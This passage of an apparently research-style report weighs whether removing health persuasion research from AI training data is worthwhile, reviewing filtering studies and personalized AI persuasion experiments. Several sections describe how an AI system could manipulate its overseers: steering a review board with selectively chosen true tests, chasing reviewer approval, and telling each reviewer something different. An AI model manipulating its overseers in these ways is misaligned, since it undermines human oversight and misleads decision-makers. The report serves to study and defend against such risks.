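The last step is to randomly assign people either to discuss a decision, such as whether to get a flu shot, with one of the models or to have a control conversation. Asking for their opinion right afterwards would make the results comparable with those of the political studies. Checking vaccination records some months later would show whether they acted on that opinion.

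The experiment would have to be large. Judging by the margins of error in Hackenburg's results, people's final ratings vary by about 15 points after allowing for their starting views. Each version would then need roughly 3,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, or about 14,000 for a half-point difference. That is feasible, since Hackenburg's team recruited more people than that. The models could be fairly small, because an 8-billion-parameter model had a measurable persuasive effect.

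If the filtered models persuaded people as well as the others, there would be little reason to withhold the literature. If they did clearly worse, it would be worth giving them a one-page summary of the missing techniques and testing them again. If the summary closed the gap, withholding the literature would protect people only from systems whose users never supplied such a summary.

Another approach, which requires less computing, is to trace persuasive replies back to the documents a model learned from. The simplest method is to search the training data for similar wording. More elaborate methods estimate how much less likely a reply would have been if the model had been trained without a given document. Tracing should work best for facts. If a chatbot tells a patient that the flu shot contains no live virus, tracing will probably lead to virology papers and public health leaflets. The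 chatbot's choice to ask about the patient's grandchild first would be much harder to trace, because a great many documents contain conversations that take a similar turn. Tracing would therefore tend to miss conversational skill, and it can't replace a comparison of models trained with and without the literature.

None of the studies described here traced replies in this way or ran the full comparison, so the cases for and against filtering both lack their most important piece of evidence. Behavioral research may contribute more than its share of the text suggests, but the results so far give more support to other sources.

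### A biomedical system full of facts

If a developer trained a system on medical journals without the persuasion studies and asked it to propose new drugs, the system could still be persuasive. It would keep its medical facts and could produce them faster than any reviewer could check them. In Hackenburg's experiments, producing many facts was the most effective way for a model to persuade people.

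A persuader can also use facts to influence people without lying and with hardly any psychology. Cheng and You's experiment is based on a theory economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader influences a perfectly rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose 30 of 100 drug candidates work, and a review board funds any candidate it thinks has at least a 50% chance of success. If an AI system runs tests that identify exactly which ones work, the board funds those 30. If the system provides no tests, the board funds none.

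The system could instead choose a weaker test that all 30 good candidates pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. The board knows how weak the test is, correctly works out that a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of working, and so funds all 60. Every statement the board hears is true, and the system only needs to know how sure the board members want to be. A real board could ask for a better test, but only if it knew one existed.

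Such a system may be less persuasive than a general chatbot. A model trained only on journals would have seen few conversations, so the developer would have to teach it to hold one, which would bring back some of the human material the filter was meant to keep out. Facts also change behavior less than they change opinions. In Albarracín's review, interventions aimed at people's knowledge barely changed what they did, so a system that recites facts about cholesterol may not get many people to take their statins.

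That does little to reduce the risk of a system manipulating its overseers, because overseers approve or reject a proposal mainly on their opinion of whether it is sound. The risk also depends on whether the system has any incentive to persuade them. Hackenburg's models were instructed to persuade, and Wen's were rewarded for approval. A biomedical system that is rewarded whenever reviewers accept its proposals would have the same incentive as Wen's models, even if its training data contained no studies of persuasion. A developer could reduce that incentive by rewarding the system for results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a predicted molecule binds to its target in the laboratory.

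## Can training data be filtered by subject, and what does that achieve?

Filtering training data can keep a specialist subject out of a language model, though researchers have tested this only on fairly small models. Models trained without medical text do little better than guessing on medical exams, but they know nearly as much biology as models trained on unfiltered data. None of these experiments removed health behavior research, so the case for filtering it rests on results from removing medicine, weapons-related biology or single facts.

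### How a filter works

A developer who wants to exclude health behavior research from a biomedical system first writes a rule for what to remove and what to keep. The rule might remove trials of pill reminders but keep trials of the pills themselves. People or a large language model then use the rule to label a sample of several thousand papers. The sample should include near misses, such as papers on how bacteria adhere to catheters, because a filter trained only on easy cases will fail on hard ones.

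The developer uses the labeled papers to train a classifier, a small model that scores how likely any new paper is to belong to the unwanted subject. A large language model could do this too, but running it on hundreds of millions of documents would cost too much. The developer then picks a threshold and removes every paper that scores above it. To test the filter, the developer trains one model on the filtered collection and another on the full collection, and tests both on the removed subject and on the subjects meant to stay. The filter has worked if the model trained on the filtered collection does much worse on the removed subject and about as well on everything else.

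A classifier's recall is the share of unwanted papers that it catches, and its precision is the share of the papers it removes that were unwanted. Suppose 3% of a million papers, or 30,000, are on the unwanted subject, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a precision of 80%. It catches 28,500 unwanted papers and misses 1,500. Those 28,500 are 80% of everything it removes, so it removes 35,625 papers, including 7,125 that the developer wanted to keep.

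The 1,500 missed papers are about as many as all the randomized trials of motivational interviewing (MI). They are unlikely to be typical of the subject, because a classifier tends to miss papers that don't resemble the others. For example, Fugh-Berman and Ahari's article on how drug salespeople win over doctors looks nothing like a trial of pill reminders.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Precision also falls when the unwanted subject is rarer. The five literatures on health behavior and health communication probably make up no more than 1% of medical papers. If 10,000 of the million papers were unwanted, the same classifier would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly remove about 7,300 others, so its precision would be about 57%.

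### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for a biomedical system, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

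One study compared two methods of filtering training data. Document filtering keeps or removes a whole page. Token filtering works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, so it can cut two medical sentences from a page about farming. In one version of token filtering, the model still processes the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

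Medical text was widely scattered, and only about 23% of pages had no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and left small amounts of medical text on other pages.

Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to the whole collection.

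Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well. An unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest model with placeholders, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced about a 30-fold slowdown. Both methods worked better on larger models.

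On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on more distant subjects. The two methods differ less on the exams than in the 7,000-fold and 30-fold figures, because a model can't do much worse than guessing. The difference was clearer when the models answered health questions in their own words. Models with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a smaller effect.

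Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content, which they defined as covering symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, physiology and the drug industry, but not psychology, psychiatry, public health, or health policy and education. A developer who wanted to filter out health behavior research would need a similar boundary, but would remove the subjects that Rathi and Radford kept.

Rathi and Radford put medical questions to models trained on data with most medical text filtered out. When asked how adults get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another, asked whether a diabetic eye disease can be corrected, recommended approaching therapy "with empathy and understanding". These are only two answers from small models, but they suggest that a model can learn a counselor's tone from training data with very little medical text.

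The experiment shows that a classifier can separate clinical medicine from related subjects well enough to make a large difference. Filtering out writing on persuasion might not work as well, because much of it uses ordinary words, while medicine has a distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also didn't report separately how much their models knew about psychology or public health, so it is unclear how much the filter reduced that knowledge too.

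Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. A developer who specializes a finished general model in biomedicine starts even later, after the model has already learned from the unwanted text.

### Removing dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested document filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The goal was to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the study used less dangerous knowledge from virology and related fields as a stand-in. The filter started with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A strict procedure removed every document containing at least two of these terms, while a more lenient one sent those documents to a classifier for a second check. Using both stages on more than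 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The blocklist had a recall of 98% on a set of test documents but a precision of 44%. The test was hard because many of the harmless documents were also about biology.

The table shows the results for the unfiltered model and the two main filters. Each question had four answers, so guessing would score 25%. One version of the test showed the model all four options. The other measured which answer the model gave the highest probability, without showing it the options together.

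| Filter | Documents removed (main phase, final phase of pretraining) | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options not shown | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with a classifier added in the final phase | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models fell to about chance when they couldn't compare the options, but stayed well above it when they could. Some of that remaining score may come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain in the questions they kept.

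General scores hardly changed, although the blocklist removed a lot of harmless text. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the *Deep Ignorance* project, concludes in a blog post that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. This conclusion may not hold for a system trained only on journals. When a filter wrongly removes a page from the open web, many other pages contain the same information, but a wrongly removed drug trial may be the only source for its result.

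Filtering had a smaller effect at Anthropic, where Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model had beaten guessing by only 8.7 points, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. They describe the 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction because they measure it against those 8.7 points. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, science, code or prose.

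Chen, Tucker and colleagues also compared six kinds of classifier. They had no labeled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. A large model with written instructions did best on these examples. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the generated examples. A developer filtering health behavior research should therefore measure precision and recall on real papers.

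Companies also filter training data for other reasons. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of one recent model removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and plan to add filters for individual harms later.

### Filtering health behavior research

A developer who wanted to remove health behavior research wouldn't have to label everything from scratch, because most papers in PubMed already have subject headings. Papers under Motivational Interviewing or Medication Adherence could serve as the first examples of what to remove, and the catalog of behavior change techniques could supply more labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers similarly used topic labels to remove biology, 3.7% of the text, from a model's Wikipedia training data. They tested the model on biology, on related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and on unrelated subjects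 such as history.

The headings are too patchy to use as a filter, but a classifier trained on the labeled papers could find unlabeled ones with similar text. The classifier might even work on individual passages, although its training labels would apply to whole papers. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. Token classifiers also improved on poor labels from a weaker model, while document classifiers did not.

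A classifier trained on the headings may remove the drug trials that a biomedical system needs most. Papers on medication adherence are full of drug names, clinics and randomized groups, so if the papers to keep are mostly about proteins, the classifier may flag any trial with patients for removal. To prevent this, the developer would need to include many ordinary drug trials among the examples to keep.

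Papers that mix medical findings with persuasion methods are harder to filter. Suppose a 6,000-word report on a new blood pressure drug includes 400 words on how nurses helped patients in both groups keep taking their pills. The nurses asked what got in the way, suggested taking the pill with breakfast, and phoned anyone who missed a visit. If a document filter removes the report, the training data loses the dose, the drop in blood pressure and the side effects. If the filter keeps the report, the counseling methods stay in the data too. A token filter could remove only the 400 words on counseling.

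Even a token filter has trouble with sentences that belong to both subjects. "Patients took 93% of their doses" is a finding about behavior, but a reader also needs it to interpret the trial. If blood pressure didn't fall, either the drug doesn't work or patients didn't take it. A system that never learned from such sentences could easily dismiss a good drug. A sensible rule would be to keep the adherence figures and remove the description of the counseling, but the two may be in the same paragraph. Rathi and Radford's best classifier misclassified about 11% of tokens by their own labels, and filtering became much less effective when they added even a few more errors.

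It would also be hard to tell whether the filter had worked, because persuasion has no equivalent of medical exams, which can't be passed on common sense alone. If a question asks whether a counselor should lecture a smoker or ask about the smoker's own reasons to quit, a model could choose correctly without training on any counseling papers. A question about which CVS message did best would be a better test of whether the trials had been removed from the training data. But a model that failed it might still be persuasive, so the developer would also have to test how well the model persuades people.

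### Facts, skills and text that is everywhere

Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues on dangerous biology, but other teams had less success with toxic text. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies, because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

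If they are right, findings about what works are a good target for a filter, but conversational skill is a poor one because it is spread through all kinds of text. Rathi and Radford mention that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through those pages, an early example of how little text a model may need.

But a simple division between facts and skills doesn't fit all the evidence. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that should teach a particular thing. In one experiment they removed sentences with a certain grammatical pattern, such as "himself" referring back to "the boy". In their larger models, accuracy on three of the four patterns they tested fell to about chance or below.

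In the other experiment, the researchers removed the sentences that supported a fact. For "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", these were mainly sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. The share of facts the model got right fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with one collection of text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia. Most of the facts therefore survived this filtering, whereas a basic skill was largely lost in the earlier experiment.

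The likely explanation is that the filter could find nearly all the text that taught the grammar but not all the text that taught the facts. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose grammatical patterns that depend on a few specific words or rare types of sentence, whereas the model could partly guess the facts from sentences that mentioned only one of the two names. In some of the earlier grammar experiments they review, models learned a missing pattern from related ones, but in another they did not.

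A broader filter is better at keeping a model from learning facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that already knew English and received further training in Persian. When researchers removed only the sentences linking a fact's subject to the answer, the model scored 30.1% on recalling the facts in Persian. When they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject, it scored 24.4%, about the same as before the Persian training. This may be why filtering worked so well for Rathi and Radford, who removed nearly everything about medicine, not just the answers to exam questions.

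A broad filter is easiest to build when the unwanted knowledge is tied to names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training text, so the model had no names to associate the facts with. Persuasion has no comparable list of names to replace, and removing every passage on the subject would remove much of what people have written.

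This is less of an obstacle for a system trained only on biomedical journals, which contain much less conversation than the web. The developer could remove psychotherapy and doctor–patient communication along with the five literatures and still have most of biology left. The choice of what counts as dangerous would then matter more than the quality of the classifier.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

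A filtered model can still draw on material it receives during use. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions about dangerous biology along with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists online search tools as one way a model can regain what a filter removed.

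A biomedical system would probably have a search tool, since searching PubMed is one of the most useful things it could do. It could then look up the research that its developer had removed from its training data. The developer could block those papers in the search tool too, but a user could still paste one in. EleutherAI points out that a developer could also give trusted users access to a database of the removed material. Public health staff could then use the literature without anyone having to train a second model.

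O'Brien and colleagues stopped filtered models from using the supplied abstracts by adding circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic. The protection failed when they also trained the models further on the topic. They tested only whether the models could find an answer in a text, which is probably easier than learning a counseling style from one.

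Later training can also restore removed knowledge, though specialist facts return slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovering medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering with placeholders as after unlearning, a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

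The reason for this resistance is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that adjusting the models from *Deep Ignorance* in a way that takes little compute and leaves their answers unchanged can erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. Missing information therefore can't be the only reason the filtered models were slower to relearn.

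These tests simulate an outsider who deliberately restores the filtered knowledge, but a developer could restore knowledge of persuasion by accident. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on 460,000 chat conversations, and the models remained bad at medicine, presumably because few of the conversations were about it. The same conversations would teach a model a lot about how to talk to people, and human ratings like those in Wen's experiment could teach it what people find convincing. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to chat. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the effects of filtering out persuasion would last through ordinary post-training.

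A model can also use the remaining text to infer some of what a filter removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, compared a model trained on Wikipedia with one trained without certain articles. The second model could still predict some facts that had appeared only in the missing articles. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) similarly reports that a model correctly answered a considerable share of questions about material it had never been trained on.

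A biomedical system trained without the vaccine trials could probably infer that reminders increase vaccination, but not that adding a free ride to the vaccination site makes no further difference. Filtering is therefore most likely to deprive the system of the surprising findings, many of which are about persuasion that didn't work.

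## Can a filter keep population findings and drop knowledge for targeting individuals?

A filter that removes all health behavior research removes helpful findings along with dangerous ones. A narrower filter would keep population findings, which describe the average effect of an intervention on a group. It would remove targeting knowledge, which covers which approach works on which kind of person and how to adapt an approach to one person.

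The reasoning is that planners and manipulators need different information. A health department deciding whether to pay for text messages needs to know that reminders raise vaccination rates by about two percentage points. The average effect is enough because the department writes to thousands of people at once. Someone trying to manipulate one person would rather know whether anxious people are more likely to give in when they face a deadline.

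The rule is worth using only if a developer can tell the two kinds of knowledge apart and targeting makes a persuader noticeably more effective, and both conditions are doubtful.

### Six abstracts

The abstracts in this table are invented, but each imitates a common kind of paper.

| Kind of paper | Abstract | What the rule makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | We texted a reminder to a random half of 40,000 adults. Of those who got it, 32% had a flu shot, compared with 30% of the rest. | Population finding |
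| Subgroup analysis | The reminder added 1 percentage point among people who spoke English at home and 5 points among people who didn't. | Both |
| Tailored message trial | Women overdue for a mammogram got either a standard letter or one that answered the worry they had named in a survey. The tailored letter led 54% to have a mammogram, and the standard letter 50%. | Population finding, but the full paper would contain targeting knowledge |
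| Motivational interviewing trial | Heavy drinkers who had four sessions cut down by two drinks a week more than those who got a leaflet. | Population finding about a way of adapting to one person |
| Adaptive app | Our app suggested a walk when a user's phone had been still for an hour, and dropped any type of prompt the user ignored. Users walked 600 more steps a day than people who got prompts at fixed times. | Mostly targeting knowledge |
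| Predictor of stopping | Using age, refill dates and a mood questionnaire, our model identified 70% of the patients who stopped their statin within a year. | Neither |

The average effect is the only easy case. The subgroup analysis also reports averages, but it shows which kind of person responds to a reminder. Removing the analysis may not hide that. If a quarter of the people in the trial didn't speak English at home, the overall effect is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5, or 2 points. Anyone who knows the overall effect, the size of the groups and the 1-point result can work out the 5-point one.

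Separate population findings can also be combined into targeting knowledge. The Danish letters about flu shots worked far better on younger people with chronic illnesses than on older people. Each result is an average from its own trial, but a persuader can compare them to decide whom to write to.

The abstract of the tailored letter study gives only the average benefit of tailoring. The full paper would probably list each worry beside the paragraph that answers it, which is close to a manual. Similarly, the rule would keep the report on a motivational interviewing trial but remove the trial's transcripts. In both cases the developer would have to split the material from a single study.

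*Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (Hsu, Whelan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a clear case for removal, because even its abstract explains how to adapt an app to one user. The paper's term for such programs is "just-in-time adaptive interventions". A game designer could use the same techniques to keep someone playing.

The model that predicts who will stop taking a statin contains no advice on persuasion, so the rule as worded would keep it. Yet it identifies people who are wavering, and a company selling a useless herbal alternative could use that list just as a clinic could. A developer could widen the rule to cover all predictions about individuals, but predicting who will quit a drug looks much like predicting who will get a side effect, which a biomedical system needs to do.

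Real papers can be even harder to sort because a single article may contain both population findings and knowledge for targeting individuals. Gkintoni and Vantarakis (2026), in *Toward Personalized Psychoeducational Interventions for Psychophysical Health*, pool 53 studies of programs that teach people about their mental and physical health. They estimate the average effect, then search the same studies for patterns that could help match programs to people.

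### How much does tailoring add in health?

If targeting made little difference, it wouldn't matter much that the rule is hard to apply. Health researchers have studied targeting for decades as "tailoring", which means fitting a message to facts about the recipient. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 people. The average correlation between tailoring and behavior change was 0.074, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.15, which is below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

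The size of the effect depended partly on what the comparison group received. In *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages did significantly better in all six studies where the comparison group got no message about exercise, but in only one of six where it got a generic one. Many studies compare tailored messages with no message at all, including 10 of the 18 pooled in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*. That comparison can't separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of being contacted.

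Some later results favor tailoring slightly, and others show no benefit. Krebs and colleagues (2010) reviewed 88 studies of computer-tailored advice. As summarized in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, 56% of women who got tailored advice had regular mammograms, compared with 50% of those who didn't. In *Health behaviour interventions to improve mental health outcomes for students*, 6 of 15 tailored programs worked (40%), compared with 3 of 11 others (27%), but these samples are small. *Effectiveness of Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Depression, Anxiety, Stress, and Well-Being* found no difference, with symptoms falling by 0.28 standard deviations in both the 24 individualized programs and the 11 others.

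According to *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions targeting physical activity*, earlier reviews of programs that keep adapting to the user found mixed effects on behavior, partly because most of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit. Such programs might be expected to do better than a single tailored letter.

The best evidence that targeting works comes from research on people's motives. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, that matched messages to what people wanted or valued. For example, a call for volunteers might stress networking to people who want contacts, and benefits to society to people with altruistic goals. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was 0.20, or a *d* of about 0.4. For other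 kinds of tailoring, such as matching messages to age or health beliefs, the correlation is usually below 0.10.

This effect is large for a change in wording, and the researchers found little sign that publication bias had inflated it. But its size again depended on the comparison group, with a correlation of 0.30 when the other message clashed with people's motives and 0.17 when it was generic. The correlation was below 0.10 among patients. It was also smaller when researchers inferred people's motives from other information about them (0.14) than when they measured those motives directly (0.17), though that difference could be due to chance. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a substantial benefit, no benefit, or a loss.

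### Why do the AI studies disagree?

Studies of personalized AI persuasion seem to contradict each other. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

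In their much larger political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. They tried three methods. The simplest put the person's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations, about half of which included this information and nine other facts about the person, such as party, education and trust in AI. Finally, they gave the same information to the reward model that chose among possible replies. None of these methods ever added more than 1 point, which is less than half the gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence.

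Much of the conflict comes from the comparison group. The 81.2% figure compares personalized GPT-4 with humans who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of personalization with any advantage GPT-4 has over people. Without personal information, GPT-4 had odds 21.9% higher than the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so personalization alone raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This gain is sizable but only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.04), and each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. Human debaters did no better when given the same information.

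The larger number, 81.2%, is easy to misread as the effect of personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues treated it that way when they calculated how many participants their own study needed. They then personalized the texts from all their models, including GPT-4, whose texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) mostly compared ads that matched a person's personality with ads that didn't. They asked ChatGPT and an earlier model to write ads for particular personalities, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts preferred the ad for extraverts. This shows that people like a matching ad better than a mismatched one, but either might do worse than an ordinary ad.

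A message that clashes with its reader's values or traits can be less persuasive. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,101 Americans in which appeals to the other political side's values did more harm than appeals to people's own side's values did good. Similarly, in both experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated AI-written posts asking for donations as less persuasive when the posts were written for someone unlike them than when they were generic.

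Researchers also measure different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive an ad was or how much they would pay. In their one direct comparison with generic ads, people who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip, but personalized sneaker ads made no significant difference. Their only health test, which matched messages about exercise to people's motives, also found no significant difference. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings of ads. *Feasibility of generating structured motivational messages for tailored physical activity coaching* found that people rated tailored messages about a point more motivating than generic ones, but it did not test whether people exercised more.

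People's behavior can be quite different from their attitudes. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Caffier and colleagues let participants give away a 10-cent bonus. In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, participants gave 13.7% of the bonus in response to personalized posts and 11.1% in response to generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so the type of personalization can't explain the change in their results.

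A third explanation is that some kinds of personal information matter more than others. In a 2024 study, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave a language model ten demographic facts about each person and found that its political messages became no more persuasive. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied that the study should have used richer psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that real campaigns have access to age, race and party but seldom to personality scores. They also noted that they had measured changes in people's attitudes. Both sides accept that personalization might work under other conditions.

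One such condition may be a close decision. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks that were about equally good investments. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. With the same evidence and recommendation, 59.2% changed their ranking when the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

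This is the strongest recent result for personalization, although the study was small and the plausible range for the effect was wide. It doesn't have to conflict with Hackenburg's result. People often already have a view on immigration or taxes, and a chatbot has plenty of general arguments to use on them. A choice among three similar stocks depends more on the investor's own priorities, so a persuader who knows those priorities can appeal to them. Much the same would be true of reviewers choosing among three promising drug candidates. For most people and most topics, personalization probably adds little to a good generic argument, but the decisions an AI system's overseers make may be among the exceptions.

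### Facts supplied at run time

Even a perfect filter on training data would remove only part of what targeting requires, because a model gets facts about a particular person later, from a conversation, a file or a stored memory. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day experiment with 992 people who wanted advice about relationships. For one group, the chatbot got a file with a short description of the user based on a survey, in which a high score on one scale became "likes mental challenges". For another, it got a memory made up of summaries of the previous days' conversations. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on the number of days they had used it than on personalization.

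A system trained only on population findings could be personalized in the same way. It might have learned that reminders and cheaper prescriptions both raise adherence. If a patient's record shows that every missed refill fell in the last week of the month, the system can infer that money is the problem without having learned from any research on targeting.

A defender of the rule can reply that averages don't show which appeal suits which person, so the system would have to guess, and wrong guesses would make it less persuasive. Suppose a matching appeal gains 2 points over a generic one and a clashing appeal loses 4. Targeting then helps only if the persuader guesses right more than two thirds of the time. This reply is fair for a system with little information about people, but weaker for a general model. Matz and colleagues got ads that people preferred from prompts that only named or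 briefly described a trait, and the model supplied the rest from its training.

A more dependable defense is to control what information the system gets once it is in use. A system that proposes drug candidates doesn't need its reviewers' names, careers or past decisions. This defense doesn't help with a system that advises patients, which needs their records to give good advice.

### Groups that averages leave out

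Subgroup results help show whether a program works for everyone. In the invented reminder trial, the overall gain is 2 points, but people who don't speak English at home benefit most. A department that saw only the average might spend the money elsewhere. A program with a good average can also do nothing for people who can't read the message or reach the clinic.

The review of cancer screening in Little Haiti draws on tailoring research to help a Miami community that screening programs serve poorly. There is some evidence that such tailoring works. *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (2016) pooled 58 comparisons with 30,006 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between culturally tailored messages and persuasion. The effect is small, but a rule that removed these studies would take a benefit away from people who are already underserved.

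The best fix is to divide subgroup results by the type of characteristic. The filter would keep results about language, income, insurance and distance from a clinic, which mostly concern practical barriers, and remove results about personality, mood and private fears. Some evidence supports this approach. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from targeting by demographics, so demographic results may be fairly safe to keep, although Salvi and colleagues did find a benefit using similar facts.

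The division fails for research on culture. The cancer review includes what it calls deep tailoring, which builds a message around a group's values, norms and religious beliefs. The same finding can help a health worker use a community's faith to explain why screening matters or help a fraudster use it to sell a fake cure, so no classifier can separate the two uses from the study alone.

### Adapting without a profile

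A persuader can also adapt to a stranger by listening. The nurse in the smoking example had no file on the bus driver and learned about the daughter from the conversation.

In Hackenburg's study, even a chatbot "without personalization" read and answered whatever the person wrote. Conversation was also more persuasive than a written message, by 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of that gain may come from adapting to replies, and some from having more room to argue. The small benefit of adding a profile therefore doesn't show that adaptation is unimportant, since a chatbot may gain little from a profile of someone it is already talking to.

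Persuasion may not require much personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendations. The scenario was fictional, so none of the 407 participants had prior opinions about it. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant isn't personalized.

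Defenders can answer that the rule already covers knowledge of how to adapt to one person, so a filter should remove counseling transcripts and manuals as well as studies of personality. That would help only a little, because ordinary dialogue and human ratings in post-training teach the same skill. Limiting conversation with the system would probably help more. For instance, the system could submit one written report that every reviewer reads. But reviewers often find mistakes by asking questions, so a developer could let them send questions in writing and show everyone the answers. This would make it harder for the system to tell each reviewer something different.

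### Other ways to draw the line

A developer could filter by technique instead. Many trials already have suitable labels. *Behaviour change techniques in eHealth interventions for older, frail, or sarcopenic adults*, for example, uses the Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy to code what the intervention and control groups received. The filter could keep papers on instructions and reminders and remove papers on threats or covert learning. This rule would be fairly easy to apply, but it would miss much of the problem, because a prompt to take a pill and a prompt to go back to a gambling app get the same label. Adaptive programs also tend to combine harmless-sounding techniques, such as goal setting, feedback and prompts, so the rule would probably keep research on the adaptive app, which the population rule comes closest to excluding.

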